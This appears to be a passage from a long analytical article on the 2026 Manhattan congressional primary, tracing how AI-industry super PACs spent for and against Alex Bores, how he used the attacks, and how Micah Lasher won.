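ICE was a much better subject for an attack ad. In January 2026 federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis, and anger quickly spread to ICE's suppliers. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) covered the outcry three days after Think Big reported the ad. Most of the candidates in the Manhattan race wanted to abolish ICE, and Micah Lasher spent that weekend at the protests in Minneapolis. Bores was among ICE's most outspoken critics in the race and had called for the impeachment of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, so a link to the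 agency could make him look insincere as well as compromised.

Democrats were already facing criticism over ties to Palantir. Kirsten John Foy, head of the civil rights group Arc of Justice, had criticised Bores's time at the company shortly before the ad appeared. In the neighbouring district, another super PAC was attacking the former city comptroller Brad Lander for keeping city money invested in "ICE-linked Palantir". Democrats in several states were returning donations connected to the company, according to Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities of Big Tech* (2026). Even a sympathetic *New York Times* column, *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs* (2026), began with the admission that the ad "might make me think twice" about Bores.

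Attacking Bores on his strongest point probably helped the ad. His case for writing AI law rested on his knowledge of how technology companies work, much of which he had learned at Palantir.

Telling Democrats to reject Bores for having worked at Palantir was awkward for Think Big, because Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and Trump supporter, was one of the backers Leading the Future had named at its launch. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. Lonsdale is not on Think Big's list of donors, but he may have funded it indirectly. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that $24.5 million of the $25 million the PAC had raised by mid-October came from Leading the Future, with the other $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. In *Ezra Klein interviews Alex Bores*, Klein named Lonsdale among Leading the Future's largest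 donors. Few voters were likely to care which account the money came from, since the same people ran the whole network and Vlasto was Think Big's treasurer. Lonsdale was one of several backers, so Bores overstated his role when he told Fast Company that Palantir's co-founder had "started" the super PAC.

Vlasto hardly tried to defend the ad's accuracy. He argued that it was relevant to a candidate who campaigned against ICE, and that ads like it win primaries. Both points are reasonable, but neither concerns AI, and a voter who saw only the January ad could not have guessed what its sponsors wanted from Congress.

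### From Palantir's donations to "bought and sold"

At the start of February, Leading the Future released another ad on social media, about Palantir employees who had donated to Bores's campaign. They had donated, but too little to matter much. By Bores's own count in October, which excluded former employees, current employees gave $15,200 on his first day of fundraising, a little over 1% of the $1.2 million he raised. Think Big was also paying for text messages and a series of mailings, most of which cost between $70,000 and $82,000 each.

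By June the group was making a broader accusation. The local station PIX11 broadcast a debate between the candidates on June 4, and three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). The first, from Think Big, claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The other two supported him. When the debate resumed, Bores told viewers that he was nothing like the person in the "incessant text and mailers and TV ads".

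In mid-June, Vlasto told the Associated Press that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" had spent millions to send Bores to Congress. He said his group had predicted this "from day one" (Fortune, 2026).

This charge was better supported than the one about ICE. Groups with ties to Anthropic were spending millions on Bores, and the company's employees were giving directly to his campaign. An earlier version of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* counted 56 contributions from them, worth $186,000, against $57,500 from OpenAI employees. Lasher had made much the same point in the opening minutes of the debate, when he accused Bores of telling voters "half the story" about AI money. Think Big's ad may have been easier to believe because a rival with no connection to the group was also making the charge.

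The word "bought" is the weak point in Think Big's accusation. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, and the legislature had passed it, well before Anthropic gave its $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. The money could still influence him later, as large donations might influence any member of Congress, but Think Big gave no example of a vote or clause he had changed to please a donor. The super PAC itself got nearly all its money from a network of AI investors.

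### How the spending built up

Think Big spent slowly for months and then very fast. The table shows its total spending against Bores, based on its filings and press reports.

| Date | Total spent against Bores |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | $0.12 million |
| January 23, 2026 | $0.44 million |
| February 14 | $1.34 million |
| March 2 | $1.95 million |
| March 27 | $2.42 million |
| Late April | between $2.4 million and $2.5 million |
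| June 10 | $6.59 million |
| June 17 | $7.6 million |
| Final | $8.16 million |

The totals in Think Big's own filings are a little lower because the count restarts each January, which leaves out the December ad. On February 14, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) put the total at $1,217,294, and adding the December ad brings it to $1.34 million. The March figures may be about $80,000 too high. Transformer's tracker lists a payment of $81,623 on both February 4 and February 13, but Think Big's February 14 total is only large enough to include one of them.

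Spending on attack ads was low in April, and the Campaign Legal Center (2026) still put the total at just over $2.4 million in its May 5 complaint to the FEC. Roughly 70% of the final sum was therefore spent in the last eight weeks, including about $1 million in the week after June 10. For most of that period, only the candidates were entitled to the cheapest airtime.

Little of the money seems to have gone to broadcast television. On June 10, Think Big reported spending roughly $276,000 against Bores, of which about $244,000 paid for cable and streaming ads and less than $8,000 for television. That makes sense because a New York broadcast station reaches the whole metropolitan area, where hardly anyone could vote in this primary, while a group can aim cable, streaming and mail at a much smaller area.

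The filings list the medium and the price but not the title of the ad, so it is impossible to tell how much Think Big spent on the ICE charge and how much on "bought and sold". They also don't show who did the work. Every payment in the February 14 and June 10 reports went to one company, Lantern Production Consultants of Sparks, Nevada. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses Think Big and American Mission of paying their suppliers through shell companies to hide how they were spending the money.

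## How Bores made the attacks part of his campaign

When Bores entered the race in October 2025, his campaign saw AI regulation as his strength but doubted that many voters cared about it. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, later told The Verge that the staff had expected "a lot of work" to make it matter in the district, and that Leading the Future then did much of that work for them (Nguyen 2026, *AI tried to bury this politician*).

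At first AI was one of several themes in Bores's campaign. The day after Leading the Future named him, Tech Brew (2025) published an interview in which he said AI policy played a large part in the campaign, but that he also planned to talk "a lot" about infrastructure, the minimum wage, health care and education. In December his website still had no platform, but he told The Cornell Daily Sun (2025) that he would release one in the coming months. By May he had "fully embraced the 'AI guy' label", according to Politico's *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026). At an event that month he said he hadn't entered the race to make a point only about AI, but that if the campaign was going to be a fight over AI, he was "happy to do that".

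Bores had settled on his response to the super PAC much earlier. "Let's have the debate," he said in an autumn 2025 interview with The Up and Up, *It's the first AI election. But it won't be the last*. Within a week of the announcement, he told WIRED that the attack had backfired and thanked Leading the Future for "their partnership" in drawing attention to AI rules. The group had not yet run an ad against him, so he could not have known how voters would react. The claim was still useful because it let reporters present him as an underdog who was winning.

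Bores's language became harsher in January, when he called the group's funders "AI Goliaths" and "AI oligarchs" in a statement to City & State and said his district was now "ground zero" for a movement against them. A week before the vote, Bores (2026) recalled in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* how Franklin Roosevelt told a crowd in 1936 that he welcomed the hatred of the rich. Bores called Leading the Future's spending "a credential" and wrote that he welcomed it too.

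The spending showed that the funders disliked Bores's law, the RAISE Act. It is weaker evidence that they feared having him in Congress, since he was also a convenient target. Bores also wrote in his essay that the industry had "lost in Albany", which overstates his success, because the act passed without its ban on releasing dangerous models and with much smaller fines.

### How an attack became news

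House candidates in New York usually struggle to get noticed. Lis Smith, a Democratic operative who ran Pete Buttigieg's 2020 presidential campaign, told Nguyen that the city's media market was the most expensive in the country and that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI companies attacked him. She called the attention "a gift". Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Micah Lasher, told Politico he had sometimes wondered whether the group was "in cahoots" with Bores.

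Each attack could bring Bores several rounds of news coverage that his campaign did not pay for. The pledge to spend millions was one story. When the ICE ad appeared in January, Bores created another by sending a cease-and-desist letter, and in his statement about it he noted that some of the funders also gave to Trump. As a result, an ad that named only Bores led to articles about Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale. On social media, Bores also called it "ironic" for a Palantir billionaire to attack him for having worked at Palantir.

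Bores's April 21 interview on The Ezra Klein Show is an example of how the attacks could help his campaign. The episode opened with a clip of the ICE ad, and Klein then told listeners who had paid for it. The ad ran for 30 seconds, and Bores had an hour and a half to give his side, which few House candidates get. He said his Justice Department contract covered three types of case that Palantir and the department had to agree on. After Trump took office, officials asked for opioids, violent crime and civil immigration, and Bores says he refused the third. Klein also asked about the complaint over sexual comments. Bores said he had repeated a story from a client's presentation about how people use tissues, and that the company dropped the matter after one conversation.

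Some coverage simplified the story in Bores's favour. Palantir's only connection to the attack ads against Bores, its former employee, was that one of its co-founders had backed Leading the Future. But Crooked Media introduced a May podcast episode, *This Candidacy Is a Test Case for AI Regulation* (2026), by asking why Palantir was running the ads. The title of Klein's episode similarly described "Palantir and OpenAI" as scared of Bores, although the money came from people associated with those companies, not the companies themselves.

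Money spent on Bores's side produced some of the publicity that his allies credited to Leading the Future's blunder in attacking him. Nguyen dates the interest of *The New Yorker*, *The New York Times* and Politico from February, when Jobs and Democracy PAC, the super PAC aligned with Public First Action, announced that it would support Bores. Reporters then had a fight between two rival AI companies to write about, and in May *The New Yorker* called the race a proxy battle between OpenAI and Anthropic.

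A candidate with a famous name could get coverage without the attacks. New York Magazine's 2026 feature on the primary, *The Race to Be the Face of Manhattan*, presented Bores as one of four serious contenders and opened with a portrait of Jack Schlossberg.

### What the filings show about donations

Bores also used the attacks to ask for money. In February Cass said that "the worst people in America" were spending $10 million against him and that he was raising money to fight back. On his donation page, Bores told supporters that Trump and "a handful of billionaires" controlled the government, the media and the courts.

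The timing of donations to Bores makes it hard to tell how much the attacks helped him raise. He raised $1.2 million in the first 24 hours of his campaign, weeks before Leading the Future named him. That was more than half of his total for the last quarter of 2025, which Quiver Quantitative's *Fundraising in New York's 12th Congressional District* puts at $2,236,329. His fundraising then slowed, just as the Palantir ads and the national coverage began.

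| Period | Raised by Bores's campaign |
|---|---|
| First 24 hours, October 2025 | $1.2 million |
| Rest of 2025 | about $1.0 million |
| January to March 2026 | about $0.6 million |
| April to early June 2026 | about $0.8 million |

Shortly before the vote, Prediction Edge put Bores's fundraising for the whole campaign at $3.7 million. The last row is that figure minus the $2.87 million he had raised by the end of March. George Conway, whom no super PAC was attacking, had raised $3.2 million by the end of March.

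The limit on direct contributions to candidates may explain part of the slowdown, since someone who gave the maximum in October could not give again in February, even if the ads angered them. The attacks may also have kept donations from falling further. But the totals don't show a surge, and the attacks seem to have helped Bores's name recognition more than his fundraising.

Most of the early money came from outside the district. In February, City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026) reported that 12% of the $2.2 million came from people living there. Almost half came from California, and Berkeley alone supplied 17%. Lasher's campaign manager, Caroline Crowell, joked that "we're gonna get crushed in those Berkeley election districts". Manhattan supplied 16% of Bores's money, compared with 68% of Lasher's and 41% of Schlossberg's.

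The percentage makes Bores's local support look weaker than it was, because the Californian money raised the total. He had raised more than $260,000 inside the district, about as much as his main rivals, and in less time than some of them. Cass said Bores was raising money "from ordinary Americans wherever he can get it". City & State linked the Californian donations to his years in technology and to effective altruist networks on the West Coast. He had held another fundraiser in San Francisco on the Friday before its report.

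Bores spent little of this money at first. He still had more than $2 million at the end of December, and his campaign bought its first ads on Monday, May 11, nearly seven months after he entered the race. Nguyen found it shocking that he had become a front-runner without a big ad campaign, but groups supporting him had been advertising since February. Waiting also made sense because the 45 days in which candidates get the cheapest airtime began on Saturday, May 9.

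### The platform he offered for Congress

In February Bores released an eight-part plan for national AI rules. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) listed its main proposals. To protect children, he wanted age checks and parental consent for AI tools, safety requirements for chatbots, and a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. He also proposed a national privacy law and penalties for malicious deepfakes. Companies building data centers would have to pay for upgrades to the power grid so that residents' bills would not rise. Those that used renewable energy would face less red tape, according to *Bores' eight-point AI plan* (2026).

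For the most powerful models, the plan called for independent safety testing, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents and common standards with US allies. Independent testing would have gone further than the RAISE Act, which lost its yearly outside audit before the legislature passed it. The plan was also awkward for Leading the Future, which had attacked Bores for adding to a patchwork of state laws. He was now proposing a single set of national rules, though stricter ones than the group wanted. Axios noted that Congress had failed for more than a decade to pass a privacy law, so much of the plan stood little chance of passing soon.

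Bores's most noticed proposal was an "AI dividend", a direct payment to Americans funded by a tax on large AI companies. He launched it separately on April 20, the day before the Klein interview appeared. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), his campaign argued that if AI concentrated wealth, Americans had "a stake in those gains". The plan would also have required companies to report job losses caused by AI.

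Bores brought AI into ordinary Democratic politics by connecting it to concerns such as jobs. Frontier-model safety is remote to most voters, but Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, cited a poll in which half of Americans feared that AI would put someone they knew out of work. Bores told Klein that when he was eight, he stood on a picket line with a sign that read "Disney is mean to my dad", after Disney had locked out his father and other union members. In his June essay, he listed "our kids' brains, our jobs, or our environment" as what was at stake.

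Bores also linked AI to Trump. City & State had expected the race to be largely about how each candidate would fight the president. The donors to an AI super PAC included Trump supporters, so Bores could talk about both at once. By June he was calling its funders "Trump's megadonors". Some of them did support Trump, but the organisation itself was bipartisan.

Bores was "bullish" about what AI could achieve, according to Zeballos-Roig in *AI is coming for jobs*, and he did not campaign against the technology itself. Klein told listeners who wanted "a pure A.I. backlash candidate" that Bores was not one. His position on data centers was less clear. His federal plan would have sped up construction of greener ones, but in the Assembly he co-sponsored a one-year moratorium on new data centers, which the legislature passed on June 4.

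### A national theme in a local race

The attacks brought Bores allies he would probably not have had otherwise. Our Revolution, a progressive group that Senator Bernie Sanders founded, endorsed him although it disagreed with him about military funding for Israel. Its director, Joseph Geevarghese, told Politico that Bores stood out for "his willingness to challenge corporate power". Representative Pat Ryan, the first member of New York's congressional delegation to endorse him, did so partly because of the AI fight and thought the spending was "10x backfiring".

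But voters in the district had other questions for him. When a panel of local journalists interviewed him on May 7, they first asked whether Jerry Nadler had done a good job and, if so, why voters shouldn't elect the man Nadler had endorsed. The transcript in The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026) shows that they also asked about the differences between the East and West Sides, aid to Israel, and a plan to tear down and rebuild public housing in Chelsea. Bores answered in detail, but on these subjects he was one of several capable Democrats in the race. He said the race was less about geography than about "records, results, and about vision for the future".

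AI policy didn't clearly separate Bores from his main rival, Lasher, either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so Democrats who wanted AI rules could vote for him too. But no super PAC was spending millions to punish Lasher for supporting the law. The attacks distinguished Bores from Lasher more clearly than his platform did, which helps explain why he talked so much about who was attacking him.

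His campaign seems to have understood that the AI issue was not enough. Candidates may not coordinate with super PACs in private, so some use a public web page to post the message they want the PACs to spread. Politico found such a page on Bores's site. There, the campaign described him as a lawmaker who had "stood up to powerful interests" and fought for progressive values. It asked for this message to reach older voters, women over 55 and progressives in particular. The sentence Politico quoted did not mention AI.

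Two commercials that ran during the June 4 debate on PIX11 made the same argument. In one, a robotic voice speaking as the AI super PAC said that Trump's megadonors had funded it to destroy Bores. The other presented him as a champion of working people. Izaguirre did not name the sponsors, so the ads may have come from Bores's campaign or from a group supporting him. The ads focused more on his enemies and loyalties than on AI law.

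### Running against AI money while benefiting from it

As Bores talked more about AI money, his rivals talked more about the money supporting him. New York Magazine described a March event at which Schlossberg mocked a candidate who promised to regulate AI and then "takes a million dollars from an AI company". The attack was easy to grasp but inaccurate, because a company cannot give to a candidate and a super PAC had spent the money independently. At the June 4 debate, Lasher accused Bores of leaving out Anthropic and a "crypto billionaire" who was spending $3.5 million to elect him. Schlossberg added that Bores's proposed regulation was "a dream come true" for technology companies because it would give them too much control.

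Bores replied, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" He said "Trump disinformation" was now coming from inside the party. After the commercials, he told viewers, "I am terrifying to Trump's megadonors and apparently to my opponents as well."

Those were good debate lines, but they did not answer the charge. Cass had similarly avoided it in May, when Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto said that anyone who backed Bores to take on billionaires was "either foolish or needs to do a quick Google search". She replied that teachers, union workers and LGBTQ+ advocates supported Bores too, and joked that the super PAC's AI models were hallucinating again.

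Bores had a stronger defence available. The RAISE Act came before Anthropic's money and also applies to Anthropic, and he could not direct the groups helping him. Donors who want an industry regulated also differ from donors who want it left alone, even if both work in it.

That defence works better for the outside spending than for his own fundraising, which he did control. In the last quarter of 2025, donors affiliated with AI safety groups and employees of AI laboratories gave him about $784,000, more than a third of everything he raised. An earlier version of Transformer's tracker also listed $73,800 from Google employees and smaller sums from people at Microsoft and Meta. He could have told voters why he thought this money was different. Instead, he named four of Leading the Future's backers in his June essay and wrote that "the only answer to organized money is organized people". He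 did not mention the groups supporting him, which by then had spent more on the race than Think Big.

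## Who spent money to support Bores, and how much

Four groups reported independent expenditures for Bores. Together they spent more than twice as much as Think Big spent against him. Most of the money for Bores came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, which did about 70% of its spending in the two weeks before the vote.

### The four groups

**Jobs and Democracy PAC** is the Democratic arm of the super PAC network allied with Public First Action, and former congressman Brad Carson leads it. It entered the race in February with $450,000. In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* put pro-Bores spending at $602,208, out of $2.55 million spent by both sides. In a report filed on June 10, the PAC put its total in the race so far at $3.94 million. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in researcher Molly White's tracker of technology money, gives a final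 figure of $13.2 million.

The PAC bought television time, many digital ads, newspaper ads, digital billboards and a truck-mounted billboard for $3,330. Its reports, like Think Big's filings, list the medium and the price but not the message.

**DREAM NYC** was smaller and started earlier, with $50,000 in the bank on January 1. By June 3 it had raised $1.2 million and spent $918,782 on independent expenditures, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of the money raised, $790,000, came from Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic. An OpenAI employee gave $200,000, two people at the trading firm Jane Street gave a combined $150,000, and a few people who listed no employer gave the rest. DREAM NYC has the same treasurer and Washington street address as Jobs and Democracy PAC, but this is weak evidence of common control because professional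 treasurers often serve several committees.

Almost all of the money for **You Can Push Back** came from Chris Larsen, the billionaire co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. He had given it $3.51 million by the end of May, and its only other income was $1,500 from a law firm. You Can Push Back's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $1.9 million in independent expenditures, all made before May. About $1 million more went on running costs, including $350,000 for a field programme. In the June debate, Lasher said a crypto billionaire was spending $3.5 million to elect Bores. That was the size of Larsen's donation, but the PAC's reported spending on Bores was lower. By June 8, it had also reported spending $949,259 to support Manny Rutinel, a House candidate in Colorado.

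The PAC may also have promoted Bores on social media. After Schlossberg complained of fake accounts promoting Bores, Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts supporting him. Nguyen (2026), in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, writes that Politico's evidence was enough to suggest a link to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment.

**The Guardrails Alliance**, a new group made up mainly of unions and technology workers, joined about a week before the vote and pledged $250,000. Its co-founder Shaunna Thomas told *The New York Times* that it wanted to organise people who objected to the industry's attempts to sway elections, not to match Leading the Future "dollar for dollar" or bring in "another set of billionaires". Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows that the group reported two ad purchases for Bores on June 18, worth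 $285,000 in all, or less than 2% of the outside money supporting him.

### How much of the money came from Anthropic

Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action in February. It said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and that the nonprofit would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. Because Public First Action had super PACs attached to it, journalists assumed that the gift would pay for election ads. Within days, Bloomberg Government described Jobs and Democracy PAC as "backed by Anthropic". In June, Fortune carried an Associated Press story by Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, and Fortune's headline continued, "Anthropic spent $10 million to rescue him".

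Anthropic says it did not spend money to support Bores. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the gift came with a restriction against electoral use, which neither the company nor the nonprofit had disclosed. Transformer acknowledged that its earlier coverage, like everyone else's, had assumed the money could be used for elections. In July Anthropic gave another $20 million and stated that neither donation could be used "to influence the election of any candidate". The second gift came a month after the primary, so it could not have affected the race.

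Campaign finance filings cannot confirm that the nonprofit kept to the restriction, but they show who funded Jobs and Democracy PAC. According to Transformer's tracker, the PAC had raised $20.74 million by the end of September 2026. About $15.4 million of that came from Public First Action, and $4.05 million came from the super PAC Public First, the network's lead committee. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so the original source of about three-quarters of the PAC's money is unknown.

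Public First Action could have paid for all of this without using Anthropic's gift. On June 30 it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. A source quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) said Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. If those figures are right, the nonprofit had raised about $40 million from other donors by the time of the primary, far more than it passed to Jobs and Democracy PAC. But the total is the group's own figure, and Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* notes that outsiders cannot confirm it.

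Even with the restriction, Anthropic's $20 million could have helped Bores without paying for any ads. If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. A large gift for education also gives the nonprofit room under tax law to spend more on politics, because a 501(c)(4) nonprofit like this one may spend money on elections only if that is not its main activity.

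Anthropic's staff gave their own money, which is easier to trace. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million on May 4. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the committee had $445,842 at the start of April and sent $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between May 22 and June 3. At least $850,000 of that must have been Amodei's, because no other large donation arrived in between. From June 8 to June 11, four more Anthropic employees gave Public First $2.15 million, and a Google DeepMind engineer gave $250,000. On June 12, Public First sent Jobs and Democracy PAC another $2 million.

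Anthropic employees must have supplied at least $2.6 million of the $3.3 million that Public First transferred to Jobs and Democracy PAC that spring, even if all of Public First's money from other sources went into those transfers. One employee, Jan Leike, also gave Jobs and Democracy PAC $100,000 directly. Voters could not have known about most of this because Public First's report reached the Federal Election Commission on July 15, more than three weeks after the primary. The press reported Amodei's gift the next day (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

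"Anthropic-linked" is therefore a fair description of Jobs and Democracy PAC. Citation Needed calls the whole network "funded chiefly" by the company, which the filings do not establish. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gave five- or six-figure sums to the groups helping Bores, so describing the fight as Anthropic against OpenAI leaves out some of the donors.

### Outside spending in the whole race

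The only other large spender was a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, who supported Lasher, his former aide. It spent about $10 million, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

| Group | Main source of money | Independent expenditures |
|---|---|---|
| **For Bores** | | **about $19.7 million** |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action, Public First | $13.2 million to $15.0 million |
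| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | about $2.0 million |
| DREAM NYC | Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Jane Street | at least $0.9 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Unions and technology workers | $0.3 million |
| **Against Bores** | | **about $8.2 million** |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | $8.2 million |
| **For Lasher** | | **about $10 million** |
| Bloomberg-backed super PAC | Michael Bloomberg | about $10 million |

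Bores's supporters greatly outspent Think Big. But groups trying to defeat Bores or elect his main rival, Lasher, spent about $18.2 million in total, close to what Bores's supporters spent.

### Why the published totals differ

The figures for the four groups supporting Bores add up to between $16.4 million and $18.2 million, less than the total in the table. That total comes from Nguyen's primary-day article, which used Transformer's count. Nguyen reported $19.4 million for the three groups with wealthy technology donors, $8.15 million for Think Big and $27.83 million for all AI-related spending. The roughly $280,000 not covered by the first two figures matches what the Guardrails Alliance reported. The rest of the shortfall may be late spending by DREAM NYC and You Can Push Back, or running costs that only some counts include.

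Other outlets published lower totals. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* cites a Politico tally of around $18 million for Bores. The most likely reason is that sources disagree on how much Jobs and Democracy PAC spent. Citation Needed puts the PAC's spending on Bores at $13.2 million, while Transformer's tracker had reached $15.03 million by December. That difference alone would explain the gap between $18 million and $19.4 million.

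The PAC's total is uncertain because its own reports may count some purchases more than once. Citation Needed lists six digital ad purchases of exactly $294,142 within three days, and five of exactly $114,285 on a single day. These could all be separate purchases, but if each set were one purchase reported several times, the PAC's total would fall by about $1.9 million.

The Federal Election Commission questioned Jobs and Democracy PAC's report for April 1 to June 3. In its August reply, *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), the PAC acknowledged the concern about late reports and said it had tightened its procedures. It also explained that one digital ad purchase, which the supplier had refunded in full, still appeared in the quarterly report because of how the filing software handles corrections. Late reports make early spending counts too low, while refunded purchases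 left in the record inflate them.

The higher figure fits the PAC's overall accounts better. The PAC had spent $20.07 million by the end of September, including less than $3.5 million in independent expenditures on all other candidates. That leaves more than $16 million for Bores and overheads. If it had spent only about $11 million on him, its overheads would have been implausibly large.

Published totals also differed because the large purchases of mid-June had not yet appeared in every database. On June 22, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public put AI-linked spending on both sides at "more than $15 million". Nguyen's figure a day later was almost twice that.

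AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, estimates ad spending at $26 million, but this figure can't be used to check the $27 million in AI-related filings because the two cover different spending. AdImpact's estimate includes ads by candidates and by groups with no connection to AI. Federal filings also cover mail and text messages, but the $27 million leaves out the candidates' own ads and the $10 million for Lasher.

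### What a donation to Bores was expected to buy

Small donors who wanted to help Bores did better to give to his campaign than to a super PAC, because the campaign could buy television time more cheaply and decide what its ads said. Anyone who wanted to give more than the legal limit of $7,000 had to use a super PAC. Ziegler, Leike and two of the other Anthropic employees who gave six-figure sums to super PACs also gave Bores's campaign the maximum. Transformer's page on Anthropic lists 80 employee contributions to his campaign, totaling $263,000.

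In October 2025, Eric Neyman, who was urging people to donate, estimated that $85,000 in donations would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. His model started with the chance that one extra vote would change who won.

He assumed that about 90,000 people would vote and that the gap between the top two could be anything from zero to 30 points, with every value equally likely. In votes, that is a gap of up to 27,000. There seemed to be three serious candidates, so Bores had a two-in-three chance of finishing in the top two, and if he did, a one-in-two chance of being the one behind. The chance that one extra vote would decide the race in his favour was therefore:

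2/3 × 1/2 × 1/27,000 = 1/81,000

On these assumptions, 810 extra votes would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point. Neyman estimated that each vote would cost $300, three times his figure for a typical campaign, because New York is expensive, which makes $243,000 per point. He then counted early money as twice as valuable, since it attracts endorsements and other donors, and reduced that value by 10% in case Leading the Future responded by spending more. These round numbers give about $135,000 per point. His own figure of $85,000 was lower partly because it applied to donations made on October 20, which he thought would do more good than later ones.

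By April 2026, Neyman expected a $3,500 donation to produce about five votes, at $700 each, down from the 12 or so votes his original estimate had implied. Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups were spending far more, so each additional ad would have less effect. Neyman thought $3,500 would raise Bores's chance of winning by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points, which is a little under $350,000 per point, or four times the October figure.

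Neyman first described the April estimate as slightly better than the October one. A reader pointed out that $85,000 per point implied about 0.04 percentage points for $3,500, which is much more. He replied that he had meant only that a close result had become more likely. Each vote was now worth more but also cost more, and there was no longer a bonus for early money.

He also guessed that phoning voters or knocking on doors would win one vote for every five to ten hours of work, and that talking to friends in the district might win one vote an hour. He advised people who valued their time at less than $100 an hour to canvass before they donated.

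Another analyst checked the October model by rebuilding it with a range for each input instead of a single number. The analyst found the model's structure reasonable, but its answer became much less certain. Neyman had given an even chance that the true cost of a percentage point was between about $40,000 and $170,000. In the rebuilt model, that range widened to $36,000 to $380,000. Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of a vote, which the analyst could not estimate to within a factor of ten. The analyst also suspected that 10% was too small an allowance for the other side's response, but had no evidence for a better number.

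That doubt looks reasonable in hindsight. Think Big's spending rose from about $2.5 million in late April to $8.2 million by the end, while Bores's supporters increased theirs even faster. Both sides would have spent heavily in the final weeks anyway, so the timing does not prove that either was reacting to the other. But a donor who gave in October expecting the opposition to barely respond was probably too optimistic.

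At Neyman's April estimate of $700 a vote, making up Bores's deficit of 4,303 votes would have taken about $3 million, or some 860 donations of $3,500. But Neyman was estimating the effect of one more donation to the campaign, and the cost per vote would have risen well before the 860th. The estimate certainly does not apply to super PAC spending. At $700 a vote, the $19.7 million that super PACs spent for Bores would have added 28,000 votes, more than six times his losing margin.

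### What the outside help cost Bores

By late April, Larsen's $1.9 million and the earlier money from Jobs and Democracy PAC had roughly matched Think Big's spending. On June 4, Transformer's tracker showed $5.5 million spent for Bores and $4.17 million spent against him. Without the spending in his favor, only Bores's own campaign could have answered Think Big's ads, and it raised about $3.7 million for the whole race.

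The spending in support of Bores weakened the story that had made him famous. An Associated Press article in Newsday said he had become a national example of an underdog facing a wave of technology money, until "another wing of Silicon Valley rode to Bores' rescue". Think Big used the spending to argue that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him, and Lasher made a similar attack in the debate.

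Bores's supporters could not have completely avoided the charge that AI money was behind him. Employees of AI companies had been giving to him since the autumn, and Vlasto was already calling him part of a "doomer" network in March. But the super PACs supporting him added money on a larger scale. They had reported $5.5 million in spending by June 4, when Think Big was already running the "bought and sold" ad. They then spent roughly $14 million more, most of it in two weeks, while his rivals were making the same charge to voters. The first few million dollars kept Bores competitive on the air. The later millions are harder to justify, because each extra ad probably persuaded fewer people while the total made the charge easier to believe.

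The spending also left less money for other races. About four-fifths of Jobs and Democracy PAC's independent expenditures up to December supported Bores. The PAC had $670,390 at the end of September, although Public First Action could give it more. By comparison, attacks on Bores made up about a third of the independent expenditures by Leading the Future's super PACs up to July, and the network still had $51.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*.

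In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Groups associated with one company or the other had spent $28 million on advertising. OpenAI had not paid for any of these ads, and Anthropic had not either, under the terms of its gift, but few voters would have distinguished between the companies and the groups.

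## How Micah Lasher won

Lasher won because he led by a wide margin on the West Side and Bores carried the rest of the district only narrowly. The certified count included 107,890 votes.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
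| All others | 2,187 | 2.0% |

Lasher's lead over Bores barely changed after election night. He was ahead by 4,284 votes late that evening, according to figures in *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026). Ballots counted later added 1,834 votes to his total and 1,815 to Bores's.

### Where the votes came from

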